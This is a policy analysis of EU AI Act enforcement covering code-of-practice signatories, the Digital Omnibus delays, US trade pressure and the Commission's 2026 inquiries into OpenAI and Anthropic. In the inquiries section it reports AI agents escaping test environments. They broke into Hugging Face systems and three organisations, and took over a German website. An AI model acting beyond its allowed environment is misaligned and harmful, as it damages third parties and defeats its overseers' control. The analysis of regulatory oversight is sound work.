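Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one closest to international safety scrutiny. It objected mostly to other parts, and according to Outlook Business, it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. It still has to comply with the Act's transparency and copyright duties and find its own way to prove that it does.

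By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta was still not on the list, and neither was any leading Chinese developer. OpenAI had talked of leaving the EU over a draft of the AI Act, but it announced a week before Meta's refusal that it would sign the code.

Meta gave up some convenience by refusing to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This advantage was mostly theoretical for the first year, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. Signing also protects a company less than following a European standard, because the law doesn't presume that signatories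 comply.

Meta's refusal to sign did not lead the Commission to soften the code, which it confirmed as adequate by 1 August 2025, two weeks after Kaplan's statement. Meta was still willing to sign a code that suited it. In July 2026, days before new labelling duties began, it joined a separate code on marking AI-generated content, according to PPC Land. More than 180 organisations signed that code.

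### Pressure through Washington

A company that can't credibly threaten to leave may benefit if its government makes a different threat. Bertuzzi reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign the code of practice. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

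When the US government threatens tariffs or limits on chip supplies, the EU's loss from refusing (L) becomes exports of steel or cars and access to advanced chips, rather than one company's chatbot, which a rival can replace. The threat is also more credible than Altman's, because the government can impose a tariff without giving up the European market for AI. But American importers and consumers pay part of the cost, and European governments can retaliate.

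Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's offer to trade lower metal tariffs for weaker digital laws was more explicit, but he made it on 24 November 2025, after the Commission had proposed to delay part of the AI Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed the first substantial amendments to the EU AI Act. Parliament and the member states failed to agree on 29 April 2026 but reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

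| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models new to the market | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
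| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The only delay aimed at makers of generative AI postponed the requirement to mark content by four months. The duties that Altman, Meta and xAI had complained about stayed on schedule.

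The EU also gave the AI Office more to supervise. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. Both changes apply mainly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The amendments further restricted developers by banning AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

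The Omnibus made one less noticed change that helps companies that refuse to sign codes of practice. It removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code through a formal legal act and make it valid across the EU, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and don't need such approval. Meta might welcome this, but there is no sign that its refusal to sign led to the change.

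### Whose pressure worked

The official reason for the postponement is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The amendments fit this explanation well. They postponed the deadlines for makers of high-risk systems, who were waiting for standards that would tell them how to comply, but not for makers of general-purpose models, who already had the code of practice.

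Late standards explain only part of the delay. The Commission had proposed linking the new dates partly to the arrival of the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards bodies finish by the end of 2026, as they intend, companies will have the standards for 11 months before the first high-risk duties apply. Some of that time is reasonable, since companies need to read the standards and change their products, but it also suits industries that simply wanted longer.

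In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies called on the Commission to "stop the clock", according to a statement by Kaplan quoted in LatestLY. Catenaa's *Meta Won't Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) names the chip equipment maker ASML and the aircraft maker Airbus among those that wanted a two-year delay. Mistral also asked for one, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral still signed the code.

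Unlike OpenAI, these companies had the backing of governments that could vote on the amendments. AI Law Wiki attributes the special treatment of machinery to lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's machinery law, under which the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. Machine builders gain far more from this change than AI model developers do.

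The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. The Commission refused a delay in July 2025 and proposed one in November. In August, the standards bodies missed their deadline and Trump made his tariff threat, so either could explain the change. The content of the amendments suggests American pressure was not the main reason. If the Commission had mainly wanted to placate Washington, it would have had more reason to relax the duties on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American companies, than to rewrite the rules for German machinery. But American firms also sell hiring software and other high-risk systems, and the Commission may have found a delay more attractive because it wanted to avoid another trade dispute.

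Threats by AI companies to leave the EU are the weakest explanation for the Omnibus proposal. Altman had dropped his threat two and a half years before it. IO+'s *European tech exodus* (February 2026), a survey of the subject, lists the messaging service Signal, which said it would rather leave the EU than weaken its encryption, and the network company Cloudflare, which threatened to leave Italy, but no leading AI developer. Withheld products may have added to a general worry that Europe was falling behind, but the Omnibus did not change the data protection rules that had kept most of them out.

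The postponement may also damage the EU's credibility as a rule-setter. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), written while the amendments were still a proposal, argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them causes this damage without making EU companies more competitive. In the bargaining model, it belongs in D, the harm from inviting others to try. It applies even if late standards were the main cause of the postponement, because companies facing the new deadline of December 2027 know that the EU moved the last one six days before it was due.

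## The European Commission's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission could only request access to a model. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to its requests.

### The talks over Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos was the model that worried European officials most. It is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

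On 11 May Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for finding software flaws. Sharecast News (2026) reported that the Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times, but that those talks were at an earlier stage. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had also declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

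OpenAI gave up little by its offer, since it planned to let European businesses, governments and cyber authorities use the same model. Anthropic was keeping Mythos from nearly everyone, so giving a foreign regulator access was a bigger step. Still, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded even from OpenAI's successful offer that EU regulators could examine frontier models only if the companies volunteered them.

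Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also said that access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Anthropic partly gave way before the deadline. At the end of May, it told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The powers about to take effect may have contributed, but Anthropic was also preparing a wider release, and a cybersecurity agency is an obvious organisation to admit early. But the offer was to ENISA, which advises the Commission, rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

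In July, the Commission still relied on goodwill and negotiation for access to American models such as Mythos. Its AI cybersecurity plan therefore consisted mostly of recommendations, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### The American export order

By then, the US government had shown that an agreement with Anthropic might not be enough to keep its models available in Europe. The Commerce Department issued an export order against Fable 5 in June, after which Anthropic shut off that model and a companion, Mythos 5, worldwide, so European customers lost both. The department later lifted the order.

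According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, the EU did not test Mythos until months after the export orders. An unnamed EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again.

The order changes the bargaining between the Commission and a developer. In the earlier model, a body should concede if p × L > C + D, because a concession removes the risk that the member will go. A concession to Anthropic can't remove the risk that the American government will withdraw the product. Let q be the chance that it does so regardless of what the Commission and the company agree. If the Commission refuses the company's demand, it loses the product with probability q + (1 − q)p. If it concedes, it still loses the product with probability q. The concession is therefore worth making only if

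(1 − q) × p × L > C + D

Suppose L is 8, C + D is 3 and p is 0.5. If q is zero, conceding saves the Commission 4, which is more than the 3 it loses by conceding. If q is 0.3, conceding saves only 2.8, so the Commission should refuse. A home government that withdraws products unpredictably therefore weakens its companies' bargaining position, because they can no longer promise that a regulator that concedes will keep its access.

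The calculation assumes that q doesn't depend on how the EU treats the company. If the American government withdrew models in retaliation for European fines, the Commission could protect its access by enforcing the law less strictly. This threat would be more credible than one from the company, because the officials who signed the order would not lose the European sales. Nothing suggests that the June order was meant as leverage over Europe, since it cut off customers everywhere. But it showed that the American government can cut off access to the models, and any European official considering a large fine now has to allow for that.

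Virkkunen proposes to speed up the development of European models, which would reduce L. That will take years, and the Commission concedes in the plan it presented in July (copy held by the Council of the EU) that frontier cybersecurity capabilities are mainly developed outside the Union.

### What the companies told the Commission

In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment without human direction and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved.

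Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing contractor's configuration error had given the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Unlike OpenAI's models, which got around a barrier, Anthropic's faced one that was partly missing.

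Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that an official said on 31 July that the two had informed the Commission "bilaterally" and would send more information. The official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

Outsiders thought the Commission's response was too relaxed. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said Europe had responded with silence to the first autonomous intrusion on record (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could do little more that week because it could not open an investigation or fine anyone until 2 August.

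The next case concerned Europe more directly because OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. News reports made this public around the start of September. On 7 September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but he didn't say when. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

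By November, Virkkunen was openly dissatisfied. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies did report incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One explanation she offered was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, fines can make companies report what they know and perhaps monitor their agents better, but companies still can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

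### From questions to planned proceedings

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data.

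The safety questions covered how companies protect their models, how they use independent evaluators and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The inquiries go well beyond the voluntary testing by government institutes, where developers decide who gets access and to what.

A request under Article 91 of the EU AI Act must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company must answer the request, whereas it can leave the OECD's questionnaire blank.

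For six weeks the Commission would not say who had received the letters. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. That day the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on models that escape control.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies then answered the formal questions.

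On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had taken place in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, so some may have gone out earlier. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

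On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

### What formal proceedings would add

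The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. Opening them would therefore give it few new ways to investigate, but could lead to a fine. The Commission would send the company its preliminary findings, and the company would have at least 21 days to respond in writing and could ask to see the file. If the Commission found no grounds for a fine, it would close the case, but it could reopen it if the company had given misleading information or the risks from the model changed considerably.

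The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies of this size, the 3 percent limit applies because their turnover exceeds €500 million. The 7 percent maximum mentioned in some news reports is for other violations of the Act.

The Commission's power to examine a model is broader than any access the government institutes have obtained by agreement. It can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and to inspect and change the model's state while using it. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did, which would make it harder for the company to learn which dangers they were looking for.

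Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that it can't, and that it can only impose fines. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which lets the Commission order a recall. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission block a model temporarily, before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding of a breach. Scannell's stronger point is that a ban may achieve little if people in Europe can still reach the model over the internet.

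The AI Office may also lack the people to use these powers. Agence Europe reported about 140 staff in June, 40 of them working on safety, while The New Indian Express reported 125 staff in October. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit responsible for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended 160, four times the number of safety staff that Agence Europe reported.

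### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

The AI Act doesn't apply to "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. The July incidents happened during tests, and the OpenAI models involved were unreleased. Several lawyers have therefore argued that the Act doesn't cover the incidents.

Since September, the Commission has told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October, an official said instead that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission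 could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The argument from internal use is the hardest to defend for these incidents. Testing a model means using it, so if all internal use counted, the exemption would cover almost nothing. The argument would be stronger for a model that a company's staff already used in their daily work.

The argument from effects is more persuasive. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which suggests that legislators meant to protect contained experiments. A company whose agents got out by accident could reply that it never intended a real-world test, but it would be odd if the law protected a careless experiment more than a deliberate one. As Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex, the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent.

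The text still counts against this reading, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model and doesn't mention where harm occurs. The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market. The German website is a clearer European victim than Hugging Face, which is an American company. But the Commission has asked both developers whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU, so it may not yet have the evidence it needs.

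The argument from risk assessment avoids some of these problems. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and both companies sell such models in Europe. But the Commission would have to persuade a court that this duty extends to an unreleased successor model.

The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them retroactively. The German takeover and the incidents disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model developers for breaching their duties. Those duties had already applied for up to a year by then.

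Some of the Commission's natural allies have complicated its legal position. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other members of the European Parliament warned that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They were arguing that Europe needs new liability rules, but a company's lawyers could quote the warning in court. Regnier rejected the claim and said the Commission could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the internal market.

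Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who also helped negotiate the Act, thinks judging incidents case by case gives companies too little certainty, and that legislators should amend the Act if the exemption turns out to be broad. This seems right, because a court case could take years even if the Commission wins, and developers would meanwhile be testing more capable models without knowing which rules applied.

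### Why neither company has threatened to leave

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far cooperated. They disclosed the July incidents, briefed the Commission in advance, volunteered documents and answered two rounds of questions. Neither is known to have raised the research exemption in public, although their lawyers may have done so in the replies. Neither is reported to have threatened to leave the EU or to withhold a model because of the inquiry.

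A threat to leave would be even less credible now than Altman's was in 2023. Under the earlier condition, a company gains by leaving Europe only if B > E + K, where B is its compliance costs, E its European earnings and K the goodwill it would lose. A fine, F, doesn't change this condition, because the Commission can impose one up to five years after the conduct, so a company that leaves could still owe it. Staying is then worth E − B − F and leaving is worth −K − F, so F cancels out.

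The Commission might fail to collect the fine from a company that had closed its European business. The condition would then be B + F > E + K, which is easier to meet. But F is at most 3 percent of one year's turnover, while E covers all the company's future years in Europe, so leaving just to avoid the fine would be a strange decision.

Leaving the EU market might not end the scrutiny either. If the Commission is right that the law covers a model because of its effects on that market, a company with no European customers could still face an inquiry if its agents broke into a European website.

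The research exemption also gives both companies a better option than leaving. If the Commission fines them, they can cite the exemption in asking the EU's courts to annul the decision, and keep selling in Europe in the meantime. A win would spare them the fine and narrow the Act for every later case. While that chance exists, it makes sense for them to answer the Commission's questions politely and save the legal objection for court.

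The incidents weaken any complaint about overregulation. In 2023, Altman could argue that the draft law dealt with hypothetical dangers, but OpenAI would find it harder to make that argument about an inquiry into break-ins it has admitted.

### The American government's position

The American government opposes this kind of regulation, but it is not known to have made a specific threat over the inquiry. In July, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

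An EU official who spoke anonymously to The New Indian Express admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. This is rare direct evidence that a regulator feels pressure even when nobody has made a specific demand. However, it is one official's view, and the Commission had fined Google not long before.

The inquiry is also harder to portray as an attack on American business than a competition case would be. Chinese developers received the same kind of binding request, members of Congress have proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and Virkkunen said several American states were investigating too. The US administration ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June, so it can't easily argue that governments should leave such models alone, although it can argue that the US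 government should be the one to intervene.

The Commission has another reason for caution. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the leading developers about pacing AI's growth, and it may be awkward to negotiate with a company while preparing to fine it.

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups, by contrast, urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". In the bargaining model, her argument concerns D, the harm from showing others that pressure works. D is probably highest in a first case, because other developers have no earlier decisions to help them judge how far the Commission will go. Six months from 2 August runs to early February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January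 would fall just within Touzet's period.
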